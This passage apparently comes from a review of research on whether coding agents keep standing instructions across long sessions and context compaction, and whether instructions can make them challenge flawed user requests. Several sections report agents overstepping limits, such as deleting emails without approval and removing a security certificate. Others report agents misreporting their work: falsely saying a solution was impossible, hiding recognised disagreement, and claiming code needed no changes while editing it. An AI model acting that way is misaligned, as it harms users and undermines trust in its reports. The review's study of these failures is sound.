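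The direct wording told the agent to add the comment to every function it added or modified. Another version gave the same order and explained that an audit system uses the comment to find functions an agent has touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibition told the agent never to add or modify a function without the comment. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which every added or modified function had the comment.

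| Harness and model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

This is a stricter measure than McMillan's, because one missed function makes the whole session a failure. An agent with an independent 80 percent chance of adding the comment to each function would pass only 17 percent of sessions with eight functions. A low figure in the table therefore doesn't mean the agent ignored the rule.

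The conditional wording did significantly worse than both the direct order and the order with a reason in three of the four pairs. In the fourth, Qwen3-Coder-Next almost never complied, so the wordings couldn't be compared. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a conditional rule more easily because they first have to judge whether the condition holds. But the direct order requires the same judgement, because it also covers only functions that the agent adds or modifies. The conditional phrasing itself therefore seems to lower compliance.

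Conditional rules aren't always harder to follow than commands. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models followed 79.7 percent of conditional rules and 76.0 percent of plain requirements and prohibitions. But Huang's team compared different rules, while Tsuchida's team reworded a single one. Developers have some reason to change an "if" to an "every" when the meaning stays the same.

Adding a reason had mixed effects. It made no significant difference for Opus 5, lowered Sonnet 5's rate by about 22 points, and tripled gpt-oss-120b's low rate. We can learn little from this about the value of stating a purpose, because the rule already covered every function and so left no missed cases where knowing the reason could help. In the payments file, "Never charge a customer twice" matters mainly in such cases.

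The prohibition did especially badly with Sonnet 5, but it was unusual because it used "never … without" to require an action. A plain ban, such as the one on editing `migrations/`, may work better. Huang and colleagues found that models broke rules that banned or limited an action slightly less often (20.8 percent) than rules that required an action or a minimum (23.8 percent).

Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so a gap between styles may be due to the particular sentence. The 86 tasks come from just ten projects, so the results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest. The best wording for one agent may not suit another, since the wordings differed by up to 14 points on Opus 5 and up to 54 on Sonnet 5. All four versions were specific, so the experiment doesn't test Anthropic's advice to prefer concrete instructions over vague ones.

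Anthropic also recommends headings and bullet points over dense paragraphs. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same rules as a formatted list, plain text, prose or a table. No model reliably did better with the formatted list, and one small Qwen model did better with plain text. With 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt and the user's message affected four of the models at least as much as changing the format did, but two did better with one placement and two with the other. Each test was a single request for a piece of text, so coding agents may behave differently.

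### The arithmetic of many rules

An agent that usually follows each rule can still break at least one in most sessions. If it follows each of ten rules 85 percent of the time, and following one doesn't affect its chance of following another, the chance that it follows all ten is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of rules.

| Rules in force | Each followed 85% of the time | Each followed 95% of the time | Each followed 99% of the time |
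|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 44% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 4% | 36% | 82% |
| 33 | 0.5% | 18% | 72% |

*OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in coding agents. It has 217 tasks in three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid), with an average of 33 yes-or-no checks per task. The checks cover instructions from every source, including the system prompt, the project's files, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Three AI models judged each run. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the eight models tested, passed 85.6 percent of the individual checks but passed every check in only 28.1 percent of runs. Doubao-Seed-1.8, which had the lowest scores, passed 79.8 percent of the individual checks and passed every check in 9.7 percent of runs.

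These rates of flawless runs are low, but much higher than they would be if failures were independent. With 33 independent checks and a pass rate of 85.6 percent, only about 0.6 percent of runs would be flawless. Some checks didn't apply to every run, but independent failures would leave 28 percent of runs flawless only if about eight checks applied to each. The failures must therefore cluster, with several in some runs and none in others.

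Differences between the rules can't explain this gap, because they lower the chance of a flawless run. Suppose an agent always follows seven of ten rules and follows each of the other three half the time. Its average is still 85 percent, but it follows all ten only 12.5 percent of the time. Such differences are common. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one coding instruction at a time. The model always included a required licence notice but followed a rule on the length of variable names only 79 percent of the time. Voria and colleagues examined real commits and found that agents appeared never to follow some instructions, and one such rule makes a flawless session impossible.

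AI judges may have inflated OctoBench's results. Harada and colleagues found that an AI judge passed 65.7 percent of answers to ten simultaneous instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements passed 21.3 percent, according to the review of earlier research in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026).

The calculation also assumes that adding a rule doesn't affect the agent's compliance with the others. If extra rules make every rule harder to follow, the results will be worse than those in the table. Eliav gave models between 10 and 160 rules about the wording and layout of an answer, and by 80 rules no model produced a flawless answer in any format. This doesn't show whether the extra rules made each rule harder to follow, because a model that followed each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time would be flawless in fewer than 2 percent of attempts.

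Tests that score each rule separately are more informative. In the IFScale benchmark, which Kutomanov describes, 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With 500 words, the best model included only 68 percent. Some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. In most such tests, though, the task also becomes longer and harder as rules are added. Kutomanov tried to separate these effects by having GPT-4o mini replace words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each word to be replaced. The model handled 37 or 38 rules before its success rate fell below 95 percent, and about half as many when the rules applied to every word in the text.

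GPT-4o mini is an old model, and replacing words is very different from programming. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested instructions from real AI agents and found that performance generally fell as the length or the number of requirements rose. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements. This is only a correlation, since longer instructions may also come from harder applications. Together, these studies make it likely that extra rules reduce compliance with each rule, but they don't show how many rules a current coding agent can handle.

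More rules also make conflicts more likely. In records of its staff's use of Claude Code, Anthropic found that some requests reached the model with instructions both to document the code as appropriate and to add no comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning. Ding and colleagues built a small set of tasks with deliberate conflicts. When a project's documentation contradicted the user's request, the eight models followed the request in 67 to 96 percent of cases.

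Agents can often correct their work once someone points out that they broke an instruction. When runs failed some checks, Ding and colleagues added the failures to the request and had the agents try again. The share of flawless runs rose from 38.4 to 45.6 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 21.4 to 38.2 percent for ChatGLM-4.6. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI automates this feedback. When written guidance isn't enough, the team turns the rule into a program that checks the code and returns an error message explaining how to fix it.

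Developers can also reduce the number of rules loaded at once without deleting any. Claude Code can load a rule only when the agent opens a matching file, according to Anthropic, so rules for the payments code can stay out of the context window while the agent works on the website. OpenAI's 100-line table of contents has a similar purpose, but it depends on the agent opening the right document. Agents in the SWE-CC experiment seldom opened documentation that they had only links to, so an agent may never read a rule that a developer moves to a linked document to shorten the file.

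## What happens to a standing instruction during a long session?

An instruction can lose force over a long session in two ways. It may stay in the context window but influence the model less as other text accumulates, or compaction may remove it. In both cases the developer sees an agent that no longer follows a rule, but the remedies differ.

### One compaction, step by step

Suppose an agent has been working on the invented payments service for several hours under three instructions. The CLAUDE.md in the project's top folder contains the line "If a request looks wrong, say so before acting." A second CLAUDE.md, in the refunds folder, requires a log entry for every refund. An hour into the session, the developer also typed "Leave the login code alone today." The context window is now almost full, so the harness compacts it:

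1. The harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90 to 95 percent of the window.
2. The harness sends the model the history with a request to summarise it. OpenCode, an open-source harness, asks for the work done so far, the files involved, the next steps, and any "constraints, or preferences that should persist".
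3. The harness sets the history aside and starts a much shorter context, which contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. Some harnesses also restore text from disk. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads most of what it loaded at launch. It also re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, choosing the most recently modified.
5. The agent carries on. At the next compaction, the model summarises the old summary together with everything added since.

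In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, the three instructions fare differently:

| Instruction | Where the developer put it | What happens at compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Say so if a request looks wrong | CLAUDE.md in the top folder | The harness loads it again from disk |
| Log every refund | CLAUDE.md in the refunds folder | It goes into the summary or disappears, and loads again when the agent next works on a file there |
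| Leave the login code alone | The conversation | It survives only if the summary repeats it |

Anthropic advises developers to put any rule that must survive compaction in the CLAUDE.md file in the top folder. Rules that load only when the agent opens a matching file can be lost during compaction.

Harnesses often keep the full transcript on disk, so they could write every summary from the original history. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, calculate that with Claude Fable 5, turning an 800,000-token history into a 100,000-token summary costs $8 for reading and $5 for writing, and the writing alone takes about 26 minutes. Repeating this for every query would be far too slow, so harnesses build each summary on the previous one. Once a summary omits an instruction, later summaries can't recover it unless someone repeats it or the agent searches the transcript.

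### Rules that fade inside the window

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, April 2026) tested whether an agent follows rules less reliably as a session gets longer, even without compaction. The agent investigated a server failure in a simulated company. At turn 2, it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a written summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

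Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models but recorded compliance with each rule for only four of the models. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of its answers at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but continue to follow requirements.

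The figures for all eight rules support a narrower conclusion. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied at turns 5 and 25. The last two columns are averages calculated from Gamage's results for single rules.

| Model | No bullet points | Other four prohibitions | Three requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 84 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 → 10 | 100 → 97 | 82 → 78 |
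| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 77 → 63 | 100 → 98 | 46 → 96 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Most of the decay was in compliance with the ban on bullet points. The only other large drop was in Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks, which fell from 100 to 53 percent. The models didn't follow every requirement reliably either. Even at turn 5, Qwen usually left out a tag it was supposed to put at the end of every response, and by turn 25 it followed requirements and prohibitions about equally often overall. Gemma 4 31B showed no decay, and Gamage couldn't establish why.

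Bullet points are a natural choice for a long incident summary, whereas a writer can easily avoid the word "however", which another rule banned. Perhaps rules fade when they oppose a strong habit of the model, whether they prohibit something or require it. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that models break such rules more often, and McMillan's result that compliance with a requirement fell as the agent wrote more functions.

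Gamage's explanation is that the rules compete with more and more text for the model's attention. This is supported by the finding that the number of tokens in the conversation predicted failures, while the number of turns did not. Adding the descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, about 10,000 tokens, lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points at turn 5 from 73 to 50 percent for Mistral and from 60 to 10 percent for Qwen. But imitation could also contribute. A model that writes a bulleted list at turn 10 has an example to copy at turn 16, just as every response with an incident number is an example for the next one. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

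The conversations reached at most about 35,000 tokens, a small part of the context windows that current coding agents use. The experiment therefore shows that rules can fade quite early in some models, but it doesn't measure how much an instruction fades over ten hours of programming.

### What summaries leave out

Salle and colleagues examined what happens to users' instructions during compaction in 44 real Claude Code sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded work with coding agents. An AI model extracted 269 instructions that users had typed before a compaction and that still applied, then judged whether the next summary conveyed each one.

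The summaries lost 19 percent of the instructions overall, but the rate depended heavily on the type of instruction. They lost 6.2 percent of specifications of what to build, 35.9 percent of instructions about how to work (such as pausing for review between phases), and 36.8 percent of limits on what the agent may do or change. The sample is small, with only 39 instructions about how to work. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was somewhat stricter but found the same gap between specifications and the other two types.

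Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that instructions on how to work matter only for continuing it correctly. An agent can also recover much of a specification from the code it has already written, but not an instruction such as "pause for review".

Dispositions belong with the instructions about how to work. If a developer types "If a request looks wrong, say so before acting" into the conversation, the first summary has roughly a one in three chance of omitting it. The same line in the top folder's CLAUDE.md doesn't depend on the summary.

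Repeated compactions make the losses worse. Salle and colleagues also had agents in OpenCode rebuild a program from scratch, with three rules against cheating in the opening message: no copying the original program, no wrapping it, and no internet access. The average summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth, although the harness's instructions explicitly called for constraints. The average number of rules omitted across all compactions differed greatly by model: 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

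Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses. The methods they tested kept an average of 17 percent of users' constraints, and constraints on how to work survived least often. But most of the models they tested were smaller than those in commercial coding agents, and two of the methods, which summarise without a language model, kept almost nothing. Their main experiment also inserted a single-sentence constraint at the top of an unrelated 100,000-token history. When they used 126 constraints that were already part of real programming tasks, the best method still kept just 28.6 percent. The 81 percent that survived in real Claude Code sessions is probably the better guide for developers who use that harness.

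The losses don't necessarily affect the quality of the code. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had nearly the same task scores whether the harness compacted their context after 160,000 tokens or 380,000.

### When a lost rule becomes a broken one

An agent that loses a rule might still follow it by habit, or might never meet a situation where it applies. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often losing a rule leads to a violation. Seven models were each given a company policy, a stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that would break the policy. One policy banned emails to anyone outside the company, and the later request was to email an outside lawyer. Each model attempted nine tasks three times per condition.

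With the policy in the context window, no model broke it in any of the 189 runs. After one compaction, 30 percent of runs ended in a violation, compared with 47 percent without any policy, so compaction erased well over half of the policy's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke the policy in 59 percent of their runs after compaction, GPT-5.4-mini in 41 percent, Qwen3.6-27B in 30 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 percent, and GLM-5.1 in none.

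Chen also varied the summary directly. GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 60 percent of runs when the summary left it out. It never broke the policy when the same summary included it, or when the history was long but uncompacted. These violations are therefore hard to attribute to the length of the conversation. In a further check of 81 compacted runs, agents broke the policy in 40 percent of the 63 runs where the summary had lost it and in none of the 18 where the summary kept it.

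Whether an agent follows the policy depends more on which model writes the summary than on which model acts on it. In a later test, GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 7 percent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke it in 93 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 13 percent with GLM's.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models usually respect the general norms without being told, so there is little reason to write them down, and most lines in an instruction file are organisation-specific rules.

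Chen's rates probably overstate the danger for coding agents, because the model had to write very short summaries in the experiment. When Chen varied the length limit, agents broke the policy in 28 percent of runs with 15-word summaries and 7 percent with 300-word summaries. A coding agent's summary can be much longer than 300 words.

Wang and colleagues observed a similar failure with longer histories. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before its history was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, when the user only told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The 100 sessions aren't independent tests, because they came from 20 random seeds, each run with five different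 continuation messages.

In the more natural tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, the effect was small and uncertain. Agents rebuilding a program broke a rule after 0.6 percent of the compactions that had dropped it and 0.3 percent of those that had kept it. In the real Claude Code sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again and 26 of the 137 preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Among instructions about how to work, agents violated 4 of 7 dropped ones and 3 of 19 preserved ones, which suggests an effect, but these counts are far too small to rely on. Half of the dropped instructions never became relevant again.

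These results are compatible with Chen's. Chen always followed the compaction with a request that tested the missing rule, while in ordinary work such a request may come hours later or not at all. Losing an instruction does most harm when the agent would act differently without it and a situation that calls for it arises. A faulty request late in a long session calls for the line about speaking up.

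### Losing a decision and the reasons for it

Compaction can also change what an agent does even when it removes no instruction. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, November 2026) examines one session in which this happened. A user of the Pi harness wanted text selected with the mouse to copy without stray line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out in its reasoning that it could intercept Pi's own copy function, but compaction occurred before it had written the code. Afterwards the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better solution was impossible.

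The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction, changing only the compaction method. Without compaction, the agent carried out its original plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with Pi's standard method, in which the model writes a summary, and in 12 of 35 with a popular add-on that makes a shortened digest. With a third method, which Woolford designed, it did so in 24 of 35. This method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible messages word for word, removes the rest, tells the agent what is missing, and lets it search the full record.

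With Woolford's method, agents also more often treated their earlier claims as something to check. The standard method doesn't show the agent's reasoning to the model that writes the summary. Of the 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that the agent could not intercept the copy function, although it had concluded the opposite. Agents then repeated this as their own finding, in one case with the words "I confirmed earlier".

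That method includes a short text that works much like a standing instruction. Its instructions include "distinguish earlier claims from supporting evidence". When the researchers removed this guidance, the agent kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs instead of 24, a difference that could easily be chance. But its searches of the record changed. With the guidance, 8 of 37 were about the design or earlier decisions, compared with none of 37 without it. This is some evidence that a few lines can change how an agent works after compaction, even if they don't reliably change the result.

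These results all come from a single session, and Woolford has an interest in the method that did best. However, the researchers registered their main tests in advance, and the AI models that scored the runs were not told which method each had used. The result also held for GPT-6.1 Terra. It kept to the plan in 14 of 20 runs with a version of Woolford's method that could not recover the reasoning, and in none of 20 with the standard summary.

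### Re-reading, reminders and automatic checks

Three experiments measured what happens when a harness or a user restores a lost rule:

| Remedy | What the researchers counted | Without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinserting the rule word for word after each compaction (Chen) | Runs that broke the policy | 30% | 0% | About 47 tokens per compaction |
| Repeating the rule once, in the user's next message (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% | One sentence from the user |
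| Keeping a separate list of the user's constraints and adding it to the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Test questions answered in line with the constraint | About 54% | 93–96% | At most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens |

Reinserting the rule is the test closest to what Claude Code does with the top folder's CLAUDE.md. It worked for all seven models, and in a separate test it still worked when the rule was one of 16. Agents still completed 99 percent of permitted actions, so it didn't make them overcautious. Reloading an instruction file takes more than 47 tokens, but even the 2,120 tokens in Anthropic's example session are about 0.2 percent of a 1-million-token context window.

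If accumulated text makes agents follow rules less, compaction may restore some of the file's effect, because the harness places a fresh copy in a much shorter context. None of these experiments tested that. Reloading the file also doesn't guarantee compliance, since agents often break rules that are in their context window.

The single reminder in the email experiment was less effective, perhaps because the agent read it alongside an inaccurate summary. In at least one session, the summary described the task as deleting emails, when the user had asked for suggestions. Developers who repeat a rule typed in conversation may do better to correct the summary as well. In Claude Code, they can also run compaction manually and specify what the summary should focus on.

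Periodic reminders might counteract fading between compactions. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but reports no experiment that did so. These intervals are also too long, because compliance with the ban on bullet points had already fallen to about 50 percent by the time the first reminder would arrive.

When Salle and colleagues kept the lost text available by saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it, task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They measured only task scores, so the file may still have helped agents follow their rules. Avoiding compaction preserved the plan in every run of the copying task, but the agent processed about twice as many tokens.

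Fading and compaction don't affect automatic checks such as hooks. A hook that blocks edits to `migrations/` works the same in the tenth hour as in the first. It uses no tokens while the agent obeys, though a hook that runs a slow test suite before every commit can take a lot of time. Anthropic gives no figures on how much hooks improve compliance in practice. A hook also covers only the actions its author anticipated, so one that blocks the editing tool could miss a command that changes the same files another way.

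No hook can recognise every request that looks wrong, so the instruction to speak up about such requests still has to be given in text. In Claude Code, the safest place for it is the file that the harness reloads.

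## Can a standing instruction make an agent challenge its user?

Reloading the instruction file keeps "If a request looks wrong, say so before acting" in the context window, but the line only helps if it changes how the agent handles a faulty request. For example, the earlier request to retry unanswered card charges could charge customers twice. To challenge it usefully, the agent has to notice the flaw, tell the developer, and then either wait for an answer or write a version that can't charge twice.

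An agent can do any one of these without the others. It might mention the risk of a double charge in its reasoning but still write the retry as requested and report the job done. It might warn the developer and write the dangerous code anyway. Or it might attach a unique key to each charge without saying so, which protects the customers but leaves the developer with the same mistaken idea. A benchmark that only runs tests would count this last fix as a complete success.

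Researchers use "sycophancy" for the opposite tendency, siding with the user at the expense of accuracy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes four forms. The retry example best fits "premise endorsement", in which a model builds on a user's flawed assumption without examining it.

### What a misleading suggestion does to an agent's work

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this form of sycophancy in agents. The Google DeepMind team named the test after the XY problem, programmers' term for asking about an attempted solution (X) instead of the underlying problem (Y).

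The method turns an existing benchmark into a test of whether agents follow bad advice. For most benchmarks, the researchers give an AI model a task and its correct solution, and the model writes a plausible suggestion that leads away from that solution. The suggestion starts with "I think" and is worded confidently, but not as an order. The researchers add it to the task and leave everything else unchanged, including the tests that decide whether the agent succeeded. In one task from Django, the suggestion was that a form field caused a bug and that the validators, which were the real cause, were working as designed.

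People wrote the suggestions for τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark in which an AI model plays the customer. For example, the customer might insist that upgrading to business class will solve the problem. The customer drops the suggestion as soon as the agent advises against it.

Wu and colleagues define the effect as a relative change:

relative change = (score with the suggestion − original score) ÷ original score

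Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench (67.4 percent) without a suggestion and 32 (36.0 percent) with one. The relative change is (32 − 60) ÷ 60, or −46.7 percent. The table gives the relative change for all five models and six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2 | −22.7 | −25.9 | −37.2 | −26.5 |
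| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | −16.1 | −20.5 | −10.9 | −9.2 | −10.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (larger code changes) | −16.2 | −16.5 | −30.8 | −20.3 | +2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | −9.1 | −24.2 | −46.7 | −34.4 | −20.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −8.7 | −15.9 | −11.2 | −11.6 | −6.3 |
| MCP-Atlas (research with many tools) | −6.0 | −20.6 | −26.2 | −18.0 | −17.8 |

Scores fell in 29 of the 30 cases. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the models didn't all receive the same suggestions. On Terminal-Bench, for example, each Gemini model wrote its own, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got suggestions written by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

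Wu and colleagues also calculated the change on only the tasks a model had solved without a suggestion. Most of these drops are larger: 25.5 percent instead of 9.1 for Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench, for example. The researchers consider this the purer measure, but it probably overstates the effect, because agents solve some tasks partly by luck and would fail some of those on a second attempt even without bad advice.

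Except in τ²-bench, these scores also don't show whether the agent objected. The programming tasks have no user to object to, so an agent can succeed by ignoring the suggestion, or by trying it, seeing the tests fail and changing course. When the researchers ordered agents to follow the misleading suggestions on SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2 percent of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6 percent. Good tests therefore give a developer some protection even when the agent never objects.

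### What a written warning changes

The researchers then added a general warning to the system instruction of the three Gemini models. It explained the XY problem and told the agent to "critically evaluate all user suggestions rather than blindly accepting them". To estimate the most any warning could achieve, they also tried one that quoted the exact misleading suggestion and told the agent to ignore it. Each table cell gives the relative change in percent with no warning, the general warning, and the exact warning.

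| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | −25.9 → −15.0 → −0.6 | −37.2 → −20.1 → −1.8 | −26.5 → −7.3 → −6.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −10.9 → −11.1 → +1.3 | −9.2 → −6.7 → −0.8 | unclear |
| Terminal-Bench | −46.7 → −18.3 → −3.3 | −34.4 → −16.4 → −3.3 | −20.0 → +1.7 → +4.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −11.2 → +4.3 → +11.7 | −11.6 → −2.6 → +14.3 | −6.3 → +0.1 → +11.3 |

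The paper gives figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Verified but also states that the team didn't test the warnings there, so that result is unclear.

The general warning recovered more than half of the loss on Terminal-Bench for all three models, but almost nothing on SWE-bench Verified. Wu and colleagues conclude that general warnings fail on complex tasks with many steps, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Terminal-Bench tasks also take many steps. Another possibility is that a wrong diagnosis of a bug looks much like a right one until someone tests it. The general warning doesn't identify which file to distrust. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered completely once the warning named the wrong suggestion, so it could solve those tasks.

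The exact warning also contains information about the answer, so scores with it don't purely measure resistance to bad advice. On Humanity's Last Exam, the warning raised scores well above the original level, presumably because ruling out one wrong approach makes the right one easier to find.

Developers can't write the exact warning in advance, but many know which problems recur in their own project. They could note in the payments file that a missing response from the card company doesn't mean the charge failed. That line is more specific than "evaluate all suggestions" and would have exposed the flaw in the retry request. Wu and colleagues didn't test warnings at this intermediate level of detail.

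More seriously, the researchers tested the warnings only with wrong suggestions. An agent that distrusted everything its user said would do well on this test but would be tiresome to work with. Of the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, 298 originally included the reporter's own ideas about the cause or the fix. The researchers could have used these to check whether the warning makes agents reject good advice, but they report no such check.

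Wu and colleagues tested a more stubborn customer in a variant of τ²-bench, one who gave up a bad idea only after the agent had fully explained why it wouldn't help. They emphasise that agents did worse with this customer, but the extra losses were small, at most about 5 percentage points in any of the three types of business. On the 50 airline tasks, the loss was one or two tasks for two of the models and none for the third.

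An instruction to expect such pressure and not give in to it had a much larger effect. For airline customers, it reduced the loss from 52.4 to 28.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 53.3 to 15.6 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. However, the instruction warned agents about two of the benchmark's traps by listing "invalid cancellations" and "unnecessary human transfers" among the demands to resist. Agents still sometimes gave in. One customer demanded compensation for a flight that had already landed and asked, "Are you calling me a liar?" The agent correctly reasoned that the policy forbade a refund, but then transferred the customer to a human.

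### Noticing without speaking

τ²-bench records both the agent's reasoning and its messages, so Wu and colleagues could compare the two. An AI judge found that the agents recognised the flaw, or the company policy that ruled out the request, in 92.1 percent of runs on average. In many of those runs, they never told the customer. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent recognised the problem but did not say it disagreed.

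| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who accepts an objection | 23.0% | 33.8% | 30.8% |
| Insistent customer | 14.5% | 25.9% | 26.2% |
| Insistent customer, agent told not to give in | 7.5% | 10.1% | 9.3% |

The instruction to hold firm cut unspoken disagreement by about half for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by more than 60 percent for the other two models. Wu and colleagues report that the general warning also reduced it substantially. These results are the most direct evidence that a few sentences can make an agent state an objection it would otherwise withhold.

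The customer service agents, though, could compare each request with a written policy. A coding agent often has nothing similar, so it may never notice a flaw in the request. When agents in the *XYEval* experiments explicitly went along with a wrong suggestion, they had usually accepted it as fact without evaluating it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 53.5 percent of such cases and GPT-5.5 in 89.3 percent. Opus 4.8 expressed doubts and complied anyway in 19.0 percent of cases, and the other models did so in 11 percent or fewer.

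On SWE-bench Verified, agents sometimes presented the user's idea as their own. After a user suggested changing a method, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote that its "gut feeling" was that the problem was in that method. An instruction to question the user's suggestions may do little once the agent no longer treats the idea as the user's.

### Speaking or knowing without acting

Even an agent that has the evidence may act against it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that are blamed for something they didn't cause. Each of its 365 tasks starts with correct work. A message, a document or a note in the project then wrongly blames that work for a later problem. The agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

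The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the correct work in 12.5 percent of runs, the lowest share, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 60.1 percent, the highest. Claude Opus 5 did so in 19.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2 percent. In 59 percent of Opus 5's damaging runs, it had first cited the evidence for leaving the work as it was. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a website's security certificate after acknowledging that the site had no replacement and that removing the certificate would take the secure site offline.

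Agents show a similar inconsistency when a request is merely pointless. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave Codex and Claude Code 60 Java programs that needed little improvement: 50 textbook algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects. A simulated user then asked the agent ten times in a row to refactor the program (restructure the code without changing what it does), without ever naming a target or giving a reason. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, so an agent with good judgment would have made one set of changes and then told the user that the code was fine.

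The five models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the algorithms, Opus 4.8 first stopped editing after about three turns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 after about five, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 usually kept editing until near the end. Before they first stopped, the models had changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original programs contained.

Agents rarely stopped for good. Opus 4.8 stopped earliest, but when the user kept asking, it changed another 6.7 times the original number of lines, more than any other model, though it also had the most turns left. Agents also sometimes said that the code needed no changes and edited it in the same turn. When Opus 4.8 said this, it edited the code anyway in 24.3 percent of those turns on the algorithms and 71.7 percent on the student projects.

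These last figures may be too high. The researchers used a keyword search to identify the announcements, which flagged roughly 600 turns, and counted all of the about 170 that contained edits as contradictions. Those could include turns in which an agent improved one method and wrote that the rest was already clean.

It's also debatable whether the agents should have refused, since the code belongs to the user, and someone who asks for the tenth time evidently wants something. But an agent can do as asked and still tell the user that further edits no longer help. When the agents did stop, they asked the user for a concrete goal in 61 percent of their replies, so the models can challenge the user this way without any instruction, though they do it late and don't keep it up.

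Jiang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning, the user's phrasing and the size of the codebase, but the unnecessary editing persisted throughout. They didn't test an instruction such as "If the code needs no changes, say so and stop." They propose training models to stop and adding automatic checks of whether an edit improves anything.

### Instructions to hold back

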